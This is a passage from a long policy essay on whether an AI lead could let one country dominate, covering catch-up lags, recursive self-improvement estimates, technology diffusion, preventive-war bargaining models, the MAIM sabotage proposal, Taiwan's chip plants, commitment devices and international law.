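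Copying and theft shorten a rival's lag. AISI estimates that open-weight models trail released American models by four to seven months on cyber tasks. That lag implies a capability gap of 2 to 3.4 times if capability doubles every four months, and of 16 to 128 times if it doubles every month. But if a rival could cut its lag to one month, the gap would be only twofold even at the faster pace. A rival that stole the weights would catch up at once, but it would fall behind again with the leader's next model unless it had also learned how to build such models itself.

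Ideas leak more easily than model weights. Forethought gives the example of o1, an OpenAI model that did better the longer it worked on a question. OpenAI's announcement included a graph of this effect, and the graph made it much easier for others to build similar systems. When a company sells access to a model, rivals can also train their own models on its answers.

Leaks might stop later. One reader argues in the LessWrong discussion *could one country outgrow the rest of the world* that once AI systems replace human researchers, no people will know the secrets and no human spy can join the project. This is plausible for spying, but rivals will still be able to learn from a company's best model as long as the company keeps selling it, whoever did the research.

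A 64-fold gap in AI capability would also not make a country's armed forces 64 times as strong, because military power depends on soldiers, ships, fuel and factories as well as AI. If military power rose with the fifth root of AI capability, a 64-fold gap would make the leader about 2.3 times as strong, and a 2.8-fold gap only 1.2 times. The fifth root is an invented figure, because nobody has measured the real relationship. A small lead could matter much more if it crossed a capability threshold.

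Pruet and colleagues propose measuring how quickly a country could use its AI as well as how much it has. "National Inference Compute" would be the rate at which a country can produce AI output of a given quality. "Compute Mobilization Latency" would be the time it takes to get the country's computers ready after the government decides to use them for a national purpose. A country with many chips scattered among private companies might do worse in a sudden crisis than one with fewer chips that already work with its armed forces.

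Slow adoption can wipe out a head start. Suppose one country reaches an important AI capability six months before another but takes six years to build it into weapons, while the second takes four. The second country would then have the weapons eighteen months before the first.

### Has AI research started to accelerate itself?

For a lead to compound, AI must improve AI research faster than the research gets harder. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, call the result a self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress speeds up without any more researchers or chips. It requires that

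return to research × effect of AI on research × effect of better algorithms on AI > 1.

The estimated return to research is about 1, because research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both roughly tripled every year. Algorithmic efficiency rises when a model needs less computing to reach the same ability. Each time it grows by a factor of 2.7, models gain about 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. To sustain the acceleration, a one-point gain must therefore make AI research about 15 per cent more productive (1 ÷ 6.5).

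Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each point has actually raised engineers' productivity by about 9 per cent. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, studies did not clearly show that AI helped engineers at all. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's staff have since estimated that Claude makes them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point, compounded (1.09¹⁶ ≈ 4). Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, which would put the true effect below 9 per cent.

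The result depends heavily on the numbers used. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that efficiency across the whole process of building a model improves tenfold a year. If research effort still tripled, the return to research would be about 2.1 (ln 10 ÷ ln 3), and the threshold would fall to about 7 per cent, below the 9 per cent estimate. But OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort is now growing much faster than threefold a year, the return is lower and the threshold higher. On this calculation, AI progress probably does not yet sustain its own acceleration, but the calculation is a weak guide to the next few years, especially since Cunningham and colleagues believe that AI's effect on research is increasing.

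Anthropic reports that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It also found that Claude Mythos Preview made better decisions than people about what to do next in research 64 per cent of the time, up from 50 per cent for its 2025 models. But lines of code measure activity rather than discoveries, and Anthropic was again assessing its own product. In a 2026 survey by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times.

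Even a real acceleration might be narrow. AI improves fastest at tasks whose results a computer can check, including much of the work of making algorithms more efficient. Suppose two processes each account for half the cost of training a model, and AI can improve only one of them. Even reducing the cost of that process to zero would only double overall efficiency. A country with this kind of acceleration might make very rapid progress in software and mathematics for a year or two without building ships any faster.

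Acceleration also would not necessarily favour one country. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), a mathematical model of the same feedback, shows that when organisations share improvements, the field can accelerate itself even if none of them could do so alone. The leader would then benefit from the shared improvements, and so would any rival that could read the field's papers or copy its products.

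Computing power is much harder to copy than an algorithm. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz and colleagues, 2025) found that about 75 per cent of the computing capacity in its dataset of large AI clusters was in the United States and 15 per cent was in China. The dataset covered only a minority of the world's AI computing, and Chinese clusters are difficult to count, so the five-to-one ratio is rough. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the world's AI chip capacity has been doubling about every seven months. At that pace, a country would need about 16 months to grow its capacity fivefold, provided it could get the chips.

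How long an advantage in AI lasts depends on how much computing power the important capabilities need. If they need far more than anyone has yet used, Pruet and colleagues expect that only the United States and perhaps China could develop them. If they need little, small groups could develop them too, and a lead in chips would give no lasting protection.

### Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?

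Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, considers whether a country with an AI lead could come to dominate others through ordinary economic growth, without attacking them. Two economies that grow at the same percentage rate keep the same relative size. But if AI and robots can do all kinds of work, a country can use its output to build more of them, and they produce more output in turn. Growth could then speed up as the economy gets bigger.

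Suppose an economy's growth rate is proportional to its size, and two countries start with outputs of 4 and 2. When the larger economy reaches 20, the smaller has reached only 3.3. When the larger reaches 100, the smaller is still below 4, so a twofold lead has become a 26-fold lead even though both countries followed the same rule. Forethought acknowledges that most economists do not expect AI to accelerate growth significantly.

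Countries that trade freely grow more like a single economy. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so other countries could outgrow it by trading with each other. A country or bloc would need more than half of world output to outgrow the rest. Forethought thinks the United States might pass half, because Britain's share of world output grew eightfold during the Industrial Revolution and a similar rise would give the United States about 70 per cent. A share of a quarter can't grow eightfold, but it would reach 73 per cent if American output rose eightfold relative to everyone else's. However, Britain's rise took well over a century, which gave other countries plenty of time to learn from it.

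The leader would also depend on foreign suppliers. No country makes advanced chips alone, and Forethought imagines that a sudden end to trade might cut every country's output to a third of its previous level. It still thinks a leader might accept that loss, because an economy that doubled every year would soon recover.

Forethought's main reason for doubt is that the technology could spread to other countries. American AI companies would have strong reasons to sell their services abroad, since most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States. An American AI system might teach workers in Germany to make better robots with German machines, and those robots could then build the next generation there. For the United States to outgrow the rest of the world, its government would have to ban many such sales, lose the income and stop companies from evading the ban. Forethought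 concludes that one country could probably do this, but only with a large and well-coordinated effort. It considers an American-led bloc that excludes authoritarian countries more likely.

The argument also depends on factories and robots multiplying extremely fast. Forethought calculates that if an actor's $1 trillion of physical capital doubled every month, it would take nine months to overtake the roughly $400 trillion that the rest of the world owns. If the capital doubled once a year, which was Forethought's original estimate for the period just after AI can do all human work, this would take almost nine years, even if the rest of the world's capital did not grow. Forethought later added that faster doubling seemed more plausible if a burst of progress in AI software came first. Nobody has yet built an industry that reproduces itself at either speed.

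### Why the inventor may not benefit most

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that a country pulls ahead when it spreads a general-purpose technology through its economy faster than others do. The usual theory is that a country rises by dominating the most innovative new industries. Ding based his argument on the earlier industrial revolutions, which he told the think tank ECIPE (2025) he had studied for lessons about competition in AI. To spread a technology this way, a country needs many ordinary engineers who can adapt it, as well as a few outstanding scientists.

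The review roundtable *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025) summarises Ding's historical cases. In the first industrial revolution, Britain had many mechanical and civil engineers, and trade associations that connected them with scientists and entrepreneurs, so machinery and factories spread quickly. In the late nineteenth century, Germany had the leading chemists, but the United States gained the economic lead because machine tools spread through its industry and it applied basic chemical processes in many branches.

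Japan is the most useful case because the usual theory made a clear but wrong prediction about it. In the 1980s Japanese firms dominated consumer electronics and other new industries, yet Japan never overtook the United States. Ding attributes this to computers spreading more widely and quickly through the American economy, which led to the productivity boom of the 1990s. But another contributor to the roundtable, David Kang, doubts that Japan was ever likely to catch up. Japan had about half as many people as the United States, so it would have needed about twice the output per person to draw level. The case shows that dominating new industries was not enough to overtake the United States, but it is weaker evidence that the spread of computers decided the outcome.

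Daniel Drezner finds Ding persuasive about the past but less useful for the future, because we can often recognise a general-purpose technology only in hindsight. He also objects that the benefits take decades to appear, so the winner may have pulled ahead long before any government notices. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen ask whether AI is a special case, since it can replace workers and might drive its own spread. This is probably the most important challenge to Ding, because if AI can do the work of the engineers who would install it, a shortage of engineers no longer slows its spread. A country would still have to replace old machines, change its laws and persuade managers to trust the results.

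Michael Horowitz applies a similar idea to armed forces in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010). In his adoption-capacity theory, the spread of a military innovation depends on its cost and on how much an armed force must reorganise to use it. Expensive innovations that need little reorganisation mostly help rich states. An established power that can easily afford an innovation may still lose out if using it requires deep changes. Britain pioneered the aircraft carrier during the First World War, for example, but the American and Japanese navies did more to make carriers the centre of a fleet.

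Nuclear weapons are expensive, but a small specialised force can manage them while the rest of the army carries on much as before. AI that plans supplies, sorts intelligence and directs drones would affect almost every unit, and officers would have to hand over some decisions to it. By Horowitz's reasoning, a state with slightly worse models but a more adaptable army could gain more from AI than the state that invented it.

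### What has AI done for economies so far?

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to transform economies over decades. They argue that inventing AI methods, turning them into useful products and getting people to use those products each have their own limits. A hospital will not let an AI system make diagnoses just because the model did well in a test. Electricity spread slowly for similar reasons. Factory owners first replaced a steam engine with one big electric motor and gained little. Productivity rose much more when they later put a small motor on each machine and redesigned the building.

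The evidence from companies fits this view so far. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives by Yotzov and colleagues, in which nine out of ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment in the past three years. On average, they expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent and output by 0.8 per cent over the next three. Gains of that size would hardly change the balance between great powers. But the executives were mostly looking back on a time before the best models of 2026, and they may be no better than anyone else at predicting AI's effect on their firms.

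Output figures also leave out some of AI's benefits. In experiments by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, people valued their chatbots at much more than AI companies earned from providing them. Users gain from this, but a government cannot tax that gain or use it to buy weapons.

### How to tell which explanation is right

American success alone would not show which explanation is right, because both predict it. The United States has the most AI computing power, and Ding also considers it better placed than China to spread AI through its economy.

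| What to watch | If leads compound | If spreading the technology decides |
|---|---|---|
| The follower's lag in months | It grows | It stays short or shrinks |
| AI progress with a fixed amount of computing and staff | It speeds up | It slows as easy improvements run out |
| Productivity | It jumps in the country with the best models | It rises most where firms and workers adapt, even if they use foreign models |
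| New weapons | They soon follow new models | They appear first where armed forces reorganise |

The gap between open-weight models and the leading models has shrunk since 2025, which is evidence against the idea that an AI lead compounds. But AISI compared only released models, and OpenAI produced its mathematics manuscripts with an unreleased one. If developers kept their best systems for their own research, the actual gap could grow even as the gap between released models shrank.

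Both explanations could be right over different periods. A lead in software could help a great deal with cyberattacks or code-breaking within months. Developing new weapons and reorganising an economy take much longer, which gives rivals time to copy the models and means a leading country that adopts AI slowly could waste its advantage. A short lead in research could decide this longer contest only if compounding extended to robots and factories, or if AI removed the obstacles to its own adoption.

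A country with a short lead might also use it to take something that others could not get back. Forethought gives the example of solar energy in space, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. A country with 90 per cent of world output might claim most of the solar system's resources and stay dominant after its rivals caught up technologically. But a country with only 60 per cent of output might get no more than 60 per cent of the resources, and its rivals would have good reason to resist if they saw it trying to take the rest.

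## Would rivals try to stop a state from pulling ahead?

A government that sees a rival pulling ahead in AI can accept a weaker position later or act while it still has a good chance of success. An attack meant to stop a future shift in power is called preventive, as distinct from a pre-emptive attack on an enemy that is about to strike. If AI can give one country a lasting lead, its rivals have a reason to attack preventively, and the leader may be in most danger shortly before its lead is large enough to protect it.

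### Why a rising state cannot simply promise restraint

War destroys lives and wealth, so both sides should prefer a deal that divides what they want roughly as a war would. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asks why they sometimes fail to reach one. One of his answers is that a rising state cannot commit itself to keeping its demands modest. Even if its promise is sincere, it can demand more once it is stronger, and nobody can hold it to its word. In Fearon's account, the declining state fights because it fears the peace terms it will have to accept later, whether or not it expects to be attacked.

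German leaders in 1914 feared the growth of Russian power. Even if a stronger Russia never attacked Germany, it could have pressed harder in the Balkans, and Austria-Hungary would have had to accept it. Germany could not have relied on a Russian promise to hold back, because no one could enforce it. Fearon does not think this fear caused the war by itself, but it made Germany much more willing to risk war.

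To see how large a shift has to be, suppose two states dispute something worth 1 a year. The declining state would expect to win a share p by fighting now, or a smaller share p′ by fighting next year or later. War costs it c a year. The discount factor d is the value today of receiving 1 next year, so if d is 0.9, 1 a year for ever, starting now, is worth 10.

Attacking now is worth (p − c)/(1 − d). If the declining state waits, the most its rival can give it this year is the whole prize, worth 1. From next year the rival will concede only enough to prevent a war, which is p′ − c a year. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1 + d(p′ − c)/(1 − d), and the declining state attacks when

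p − d·p′ > (1 − d)(1 + c).

This is Fearon's condition in different symbols. With d = 0.9, c = 0.2 and p = 0.5, attacking is worth 3. If the declining state's share will fall to 0.45, waiting is worth 3.25, so peace holds. If it will fall to 0.40, waiting is worth 2.8, so the state attacks.

Fearon assumes that the rising state makes every demand, so it keeps everything the two sides save by not fighting. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, considers the most the rising state could credibly offer, which is everything except what it could secure by fighting. If war also costs the rising state 0.2 a year, fighting now is worth 3 to each side, out of a prize worth 10, so peace saves 4. By Powell's condition, war is certain only if the rising state's gain in power exceeds those savings. If the declining state's chance of winning fell to 0.40, fighting next year would be worth 4 to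 the rising state, or 3.6 today, a gain of 0.6 compared with the 4 saved by peace.

| Value to the declining state | Share falls to 0.45 | Share falls to 0.40 | Share falls to 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacking now | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Waiting, if the rising state keeps all the savings from peace | 3.25 | 2.8 | 1 |
| Waiting, if the rising state gives them all away | 6.85 | 6.4 | 2.89 |

A fall to 0.40 therefore leads to war only if the rising state drives the hardest possible bargain, whereas a fall to 0.01 leads to war however generous the rising state is, because it can't credibly promise enough. A decisive strategic advantage would be a shift as large as the fall to 0.01, while an ordinary lead in AI would probably still allow a deal.

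*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's reasoning to superintelligence and finds a significant risk of war. But nuclear weapons make the cost of war, c, much higher than in the example. If c were above 0.4, the declining state would get less than 1 from attacking, and it could get 1 from a single year of peace. It would then have no reason to attack, however far its share fell, unless it expected something worse than losing the whole dispute, such as its own destruction. Patell and Guest warn that a government that feared for its country's survival might accept even the risk of nuclear war.

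Governments' behaviour since 1945 fits this reasoning fairly well. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union to prevent the Soviet bomb, although it had a nuclear monopoly until 1949. In 1963 and 1964 it considered attacking China's nuclear programme and decided not to. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, and Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in 2025. None of those three countries had nuclear weapons, so the attackers risked much less.

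### When rivals cannot see the rise

In Fearon's model, power shifts by itself, as when one economy outgrows another. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, point out that most large, rapid shifts come from military investments that a government chooses to make. If rivals can see such an investment perfectly, the threat of preventive war deters the government from making it, and peace holds. If they can't, the government may be tempted to arm in secret before they can stop it. Because rivals know this, they may attack without conclusive evidence. In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq largely over suspected weapons programmes, and its inspectors later found no stockpiles.

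Satellites can photograph a large data centre, but they can't show whether its chips are being used to answer customers' questions or to design a more powerful AI model. A state that threatened to attack anyone building large data centres would therefore be forbidding a huge amount of ordinary business. A threat limited to dangerous research would be more reasonable, but rivals would have difficulty telling when to carry it out.

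### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes a form of deterrence based on sabotage, which is much cheaper than war. Its authors are Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They believe the great powers are already approaching a situation where none dares to seek AI dominance, because the others would disable its project. They call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.

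Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) defend the proposal in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They restate its argument that the only country with superintelligence could invent weapons much faster than anyone else and might even overcome nuclear deterrence, and that its rivals could not trust it to hold back. Hendrycks and Khoja expect a country seeking dominance to use an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out all AI research without people. That country might lose control of the result, so even its allies would have reason to worry.

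Rivals can also act to stop a state from pulling ahead. The most advanced projects need enormous data centres, which give off so much heat that a government can't easily hide them underground. Most AI companies have poor security. Hendrycks and Khoja say the supply chains for AI chips are so fragile that a powerful state could block them for months or years.

The threatened response would rise in steps:

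1. A state spies on the rival's project to learn how far it has got.
2. It sabotages training covertly, for example through hackers or bribed employees.
3. It openly attacks the data centre's computers or power supply with cyberweapons.
4. It strikes the data centre physically.

Each step is supposed to warn the rival before the next is taken. To make accidents and wider war less likely, the plan's supporters want governments to agree in advance which activities would provoke which response. They would put data centres far from cities, so that a strike would kill fewer people, and avoid fortifying them in ways that rivals might see as preparing for a bid for dominance. They also propose inspections, helped by AI and technology that verifies where chips are.

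Under MAIM, a state would attack a rival's AI project before it succeeded, whereas nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this with American efforts against Iran's nuclear programme. They want MAIM to last only until governments can verify a more stable arrangement.

### Would the threat of sabotage work?

The political scientist Iskander Rehman and his RAND colleagues Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr fear that a state with poor intelligence about its rivals would attack too early. Jason Ross Arnold, another critic, adds that a sudden advance could catch rivals by surprise. The Modern War Institute essay similarly argues that rivals would find it hard to recognise superintelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that any race for superintelligence has these dangers, with or without MAIM, and that inspections would reduce them. But a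 government that has publicly promised to attack may find a mistaken report harder to ignore, because its reputation is at stake. Inspections would help most, but they require rivals who distrust each other to cooperate.

The red line is also hard to draw. Hendrycks and Khoja would put it at a large number of AI systems building the next generation without human help. AI already does much of the coding at the leading companies, so the last human contributions might disappear gradually, with no event for a foreign government to notice. David Abecassis, another critic of the plan, warns that the process of AI building AI could take only days or weeks, leaving no time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that it takes months or years in most projections, and that inspections would make earlier red lines possible.

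Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that deterrence can work without exact red lines. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and nobody has shut down the American power grid. This is weak evidence, because rivals may have had other reasons to leave the grid alone. The comparison with vague legal terms such as "reasonable" is also weak. Those terms work because a court can settle what they mean, and two governments that disagree about a red line have no such court.

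Rehman and his colleagues raise a more basic objection. A government that gives up its project loses it, just as it would if a rival sabotaged it. Suppose a project costs 1, success would be worth 100, and a rival can stop it with probability s. Trying is then worth 100(1 − s) − 1 on average, so the threat deters only if s is above 99 per cent. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that threats could steer a government towards safer methods and force it to spend money on protection. This helps their case considerably, because the threat works much better if governments can keep most of AI's benefits without racing. If slower development that rivals would tolerate were worth 50, racing would be the better choice only if s were below 49 per cent.

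Even successful sabotage sets a country back only temporarily. If a country could rebuild as fast as the world's AI chip capacity has been growing, it would recover from losing half its chips in about seven months, and from losing 90 per cent in about 23. It would probably also rebuild with better protection. After Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq started a larger, secret programme to enrich uranium.

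A government could protect its project by spreading the work over many data centres, though this might slow training. Hendrycks and Khoja expect serious protection to take so much time and effort that the project would fall behind. They would also take fortification as a sign of hostile intentions. By contrast, Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend that the United States make its AI industry resilient, so that rivals would gain little by attacking it.

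Both sides draw on the Cold War, when the superpowers protected their missiles but agreed in 1972 to limit the defences that might have protected their cities. Hendrycks and Khoja in effect treat data centres like the cities, which had to stay exposed so that nobody would dare to start a war. Frelinger and Mueller treat them like the missiles, which were less tempting targets if a surprise attack could not destroy them. The better comparison depends on what an AI lead would do. If it would leave rivals defenceless, resilient data centres would rule out sabotage, and rivals would have to choose between war and submission. If it would give a smaller advantage, resilience seems safer, because it removes a tempting target without threatening anyone's survival.

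Escalation is probably the most serious danger. Rehman and his colleagues call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive", while Hendrycks and Khoja regard it as self-defence against a bid for total power. Whatever the law permits, a government whose data centre had just been attacked would be unlikely to see the attack as self-defence. The American campaign against Iran shows how sabotage can lead to open attack. Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010 and widely attributed to the United States and Israel, damaged Iranian centrifuges and slowed the country's nuclear programme, but in 2025 both countries bombed Iran anyway. China, unlike Iran, could respond to such an escalation with nuclear weapons.

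Hendrycks and Khoja also maintain that MAIM would work even if the victim could not tell who had attacked it. But this uncertainty weakens their plan to use small attacks as warnings. If a training run fails for no clear reason, its owner may blame a software fault or the wrong country, and learn nothing about its rivals' red lines. Telling a rival to stop a project already under way is also compellence, which nuclear-armed states have rarely achieved even against opponents without nuclear weapons.

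Governments may not take AI seriously enough to behave as the theory expects. Wildeford rejects the proposal in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*. Hendrycks and Khoja report that Wildeford, Oscar Delaney and Abecassis doubt whether states would have the foresight to consider aggressive measures. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that intelligence services and cyber commands need little excuse to spy on rivals and prepare attacks. That is true of these less aggressive measures, but only a political leader could order a strike on another nuclear power. The US government would hardly have moved to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China if it had thought Chinese AI threatened its survival.

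### Taiwan's chip plants

A rival could also attack the supply of chips. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes most of the world's advanced chips within easy range of Chinese missiles. Thompson argues in Stratechery that China has a strong incentive to leave Taiwan alone as long as it needs those chips. Cutting China off gives it less to lose by destroying the plants. If AI became as important as nuclear weapons and China could not have it, China's best move might be to prevent anyone else from having it.

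Thompson uses this argument against Amodei, who wants to stop sales of advanced chips to China. Thompson criticises Amodei for ignoring how China might react, but admits that selling the chips, as he prefers, would help adversaries develop autonomous weapons sooner.

Export controls weaken one of China's reasons not to attack Taiwan, but others would remain. If it attacked, China would risk war with the United States, lose a great deal of trade and probably kill many people whom it regards as its own citizens. It would also lose the less advanced chips that it still buys from Taiwan.

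Destroying Taiwan's chip plants would not remove the American lead, at least at first. The United States would keep its existing chips, and it appears to have far more than China. TSMC also makes advanced chips in Arizona. China would benefit only if its own factories could produce chips faster than other factories outside Taiwan, or if the United States' existing chips were too few to reach the capability China feared.

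Supporters of export controls can start from Thompson's own premise. If AI will matter as much as nuclear weapons, selling chips to a rival speeds up that rival's rise, and the United States would then be the one facing a dangerous shift in power. Controls are a mild preventive action, since they slow a rival without destroying anything. They are also easy to reverse, which makes them useful in negotiations.

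The best policy depends on timing. If the decisive systems are a year or two away, as Amodei thinks possible, controls could keep China from building them first, but they would also increase its motive for a desperate attack. If such systems are a decade away, China has time to develop its own chip industry, and controls would encourage it to do so. Selling China chips a generation behind the best might keep it behind while preserving some of its dependence on Taiwan. China has not attacked Taiwan since the United States introduced broad controls in October 2022, but this is a weak argument against Thompson, because AI is not yet as important as it is in his scenario.

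### How a leader could show restraint

Governments could try to make a shift in power less frightening instead of threatening each other. Patell and Guest look for ways the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, which Patell and Guest call "trampling" them. They think reassuring adversaries is in America's own interest, because even a war it won would do it extreme harm.

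A promise made today faces two difficulties. Patell and Guest call the first the power shift problem: a penalty that matters now may be trivial to a country that AI has made far richer and stronger. If the country's economy grew tenfold, a $100 billion deposit would be a tenth as large relative to that economy. The second, the type shift problem, is that an aggressive government may replace a peaceful one, or the peaceful one may change its mind once it could dominate everybody. Patell and Guest assess several ways to make a promise believable.

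| Type of commitment | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Publicly promising to respect other countries' sovereignty | A dominant state has less to fear from a bad reputation |
| Sunk costs | Spending money now on making AI obey rules about sovereignty | An aggressive state would also pay, to avoid an attack while it was vulnerable |
| Instalment costs | Continuing to pay for that work for years | An aggressive state could keep paying until it was ready |
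| Reducible costs | Depositing assets abroad and losing them if it breaks the promise | The deposit may be worth less than domination |
| Foreclosure guarantees | Building AI that cannot help to trample others, or reliably refuses to | Nobody yet knows how to build or verify it reliably |

The United States could deposit many of its AI chips in a country over which it has little control and use them remotely. If it attacked a rival, the host could seize or destroy the chips. The chips could stay there indefinitely and remain useful to the United States, unlike money in an account. The United States might try to recapture them, but it would have to attack the host and the rival at the same time, which would be harder than attacking the rival alone.

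Patell and Guest also suggest changes to American institutions, such as giving Congress more say over the use of force. A 2014 bill on consulting Congress defined a significant armed conflict as a combat operation involving members of the armed forces that lasted more than a week, or that the president expected to last that long. That definition might not cover a first strike with AI-designed weapons, which might take an hour and involve no soldiers. New rules could also backfire if rivals took them as a sign that such weapons were coming.

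Patell and Guest doubt that any one measure would be enough if a rival were certain that the United States wanted to dominate it and soon would. They are more hopeful about realistic conditions, in which the rival doubts that such an advantage is possible or thinks it would be temporary. The bargaining example supports them. If the declining state's share fell to 0.40, a guarantee worth just 0.03 a year would make waiting better than attacking, provided the state believed the guarantee. If the state thought there was an even chance that its share would not fall, waiting would be worth 3.25 and the state would not attack even without a guarantee.

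*Hedging for Better Bets*, an article in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, is also encouraging. It models a declining state that doesn't know whether a rising one is hostile. Limited containment reduces what a hostile rising state would gain by faking cooperation, so cooperation becomes better evidence of good intentions. In the model, preventive war then occurs only if the declining state knows that the two states' goals are incompatible. On this reasoning, moderate export controls and diplomacy could support each other, though cutting China off completely would give it less chance to show good faith.

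### Guarantees built into hardware

Chips could enforce some promises that governments cannot. Patell and Guest discuss flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEGs), which would run on AI hardware and limit what it could do. Two rivals might agree, for instance, that their chips would not run a system with certain dangerous capabilities. The proposal's developers also suggest using FlexHEGs to preserve a balance of power between countries, even if one would otherwise race ahead.

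Fearon describes a practice in European diplomacy in which a state that gained territory was expected to let its rivals gain some too. Sometimes it did, which reduced their reason to attack it. Fearon concludes that a rising state may benefit from limiting its own strength or giving some of it to rivals. AI hardware might make this easier, because the leading state could limit its computing power or share access to it without giving up land.

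But the guarantees don't exist yet, and their developers think the technology might take several years to develop. Rivals would have to be sure that the limits worked on every chip they knew about and that the leader had no secret data centres without those limits. Even an AI system that refused to design weapons could help with chemistry or engineering that somebody later used for weapons. It might also help to build a successor without the same limits.

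Weapons could also have built-in limits. Patell and Guest discuss "active shields", weapons that would fire only in response to aggression, which the engineer Eric Drexler proposed in 1987. Nuclear weapons already have electronic locks, so credible locks are possible, but these stop individual officers from firing without permission, not the government that owns the weapons. An active shield would have to bind the government too, and rivals would need to trust its definition of aggression.

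### The case against racing

Some researchers think the safest response is not to race for superintelligence at all. In the paper *The Manhattan Trap*, Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman use game theory to argue that such a race would defeat its own purpose. According to the Washington Examiner's *Mutually assured malfunction and the new AI cold war*, they expect it to threaten international stability even more than the nuclear race did. They fear it would raise the risk of war between great powers and of losing control of AI, and would undermine liberal democracy.

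In the bargaining model, a government has the most reason to race if it thinks the winner will dominate everyone else, but if its rivals believe this too, they have the most reason to attack. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* therefore recommends mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war.

A country that stopped alone would still have to worry about rivals that continued, so restraint requires each side to be able to check what the other is doing. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that governments will accept such checks only under pressure, and that the threat of sabotage could provide it. They may be right that voluntary inspections are unlikely without strong incentives, but a threat could also lead a government to hide its work. The argument against racing is also weaker for a modest lead, which could make a country richer and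 better defended without giving rivals much reason to fear for their survival.

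## Which states could international law still constrain?

Restraint between AI rivals would depend partly on promises that no world government could enforce. Thompson thinks such promises are worth little, writing in Stratechery that international law is "ultimately a function of power". He goes further than most sceptics by arguing that the American victory over Iran's forces also settled the legal dispute between the two countries, because the winner decides who broke the law.

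In northern Cyprus and Crimea, the stronger army decided who controls the land, but it could not make most other governments accept the result or trade with the territory as usual. Turkish troops have held northern Cyprus since 1974, but only Turkey recognises the state that Turkish Cypriots declared there in 1983. Russia has held Crimea since 2014, and most governments still regard it as Ukrainian.

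These cases do not refute the weaker claim his argument relies on, that a government nobody can force to comply will break a rule whenever it benefits from doing so.

### Why governments keep rules that nobody can force on them

The American law professors Jack Goldsmith and Eric Posner set out the best-known sceptical theory in *The Limits of International Law* (2005). They assume that governments pursue their own interests and feel no duty to obey the law as such. A government that appears to obey may have wanted to do the same thing anyway. It may gain from a common standard, as ships gain from passing each other on the same side. It may hold back so that another state will too, or because a stronger state coerces it. Only coercion depends on force, so even these sceptics leave more room for law than Thompson does.

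Louis Henkin argued in *How Nations Behave* (1968) that states rarely break international law, because they need orderly relations with each other and a violation usually does them more harm than good. But George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom objected in 1996 that states may comply often because they mostly sign treaties that require little of them. Counting compliance therefore has the same weakness as counting nuclear threats, since governments choose which cases arise.

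In *How International Law Works* (2008), Andrew Guzman explains why states comply with international law without assuming that they respect it. He argues that when a state breaks a rule, its partners may stop meeting their own obligations to it, they may retaliate, and other states may be less willing to make agreements with it in future.

Suppose a state could gain 5 once by breaking an agreement, but would lose cooperation worth 1 every year, starting next year. If receiving 1 next year is worth 0.9 today, the lost cooperation is worth 9 today (0.9 ÷ 0.1), so the state keeps the agreement even without a threat of force. It would break the agreement if the gain were 10. It would also do so for a gain of 5 if the cooperation were worth half as much to it, or if its partners had only an even chance of finding out, because the expected loss in either case would be 4.5. Guzman therefore expects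 law to be weakest where the stakes are highest, as in war and arms control.

In *Outcasting* (2011), Oona Hathaway and Scott Shapiro describe how a community can enforce the law without police. Medieval Iceland had courts but no officials to carry out their judgments, so the community made offenders outlaws, who lost the law's protection. States do something similar when they shut an offender out of trade, banking or an international organisation. In *The Internationalists* (2017), they argue that the 1928 treaty outlawing war eventually ended the right to keep conquered land. They calculate that an average state used to be able to expect to suffer a conquest about once in a human lifetime, and since 1948 only once or twice in a thousand years. Nuclear weapons, nationalism and trade probably contributed to this decline too.

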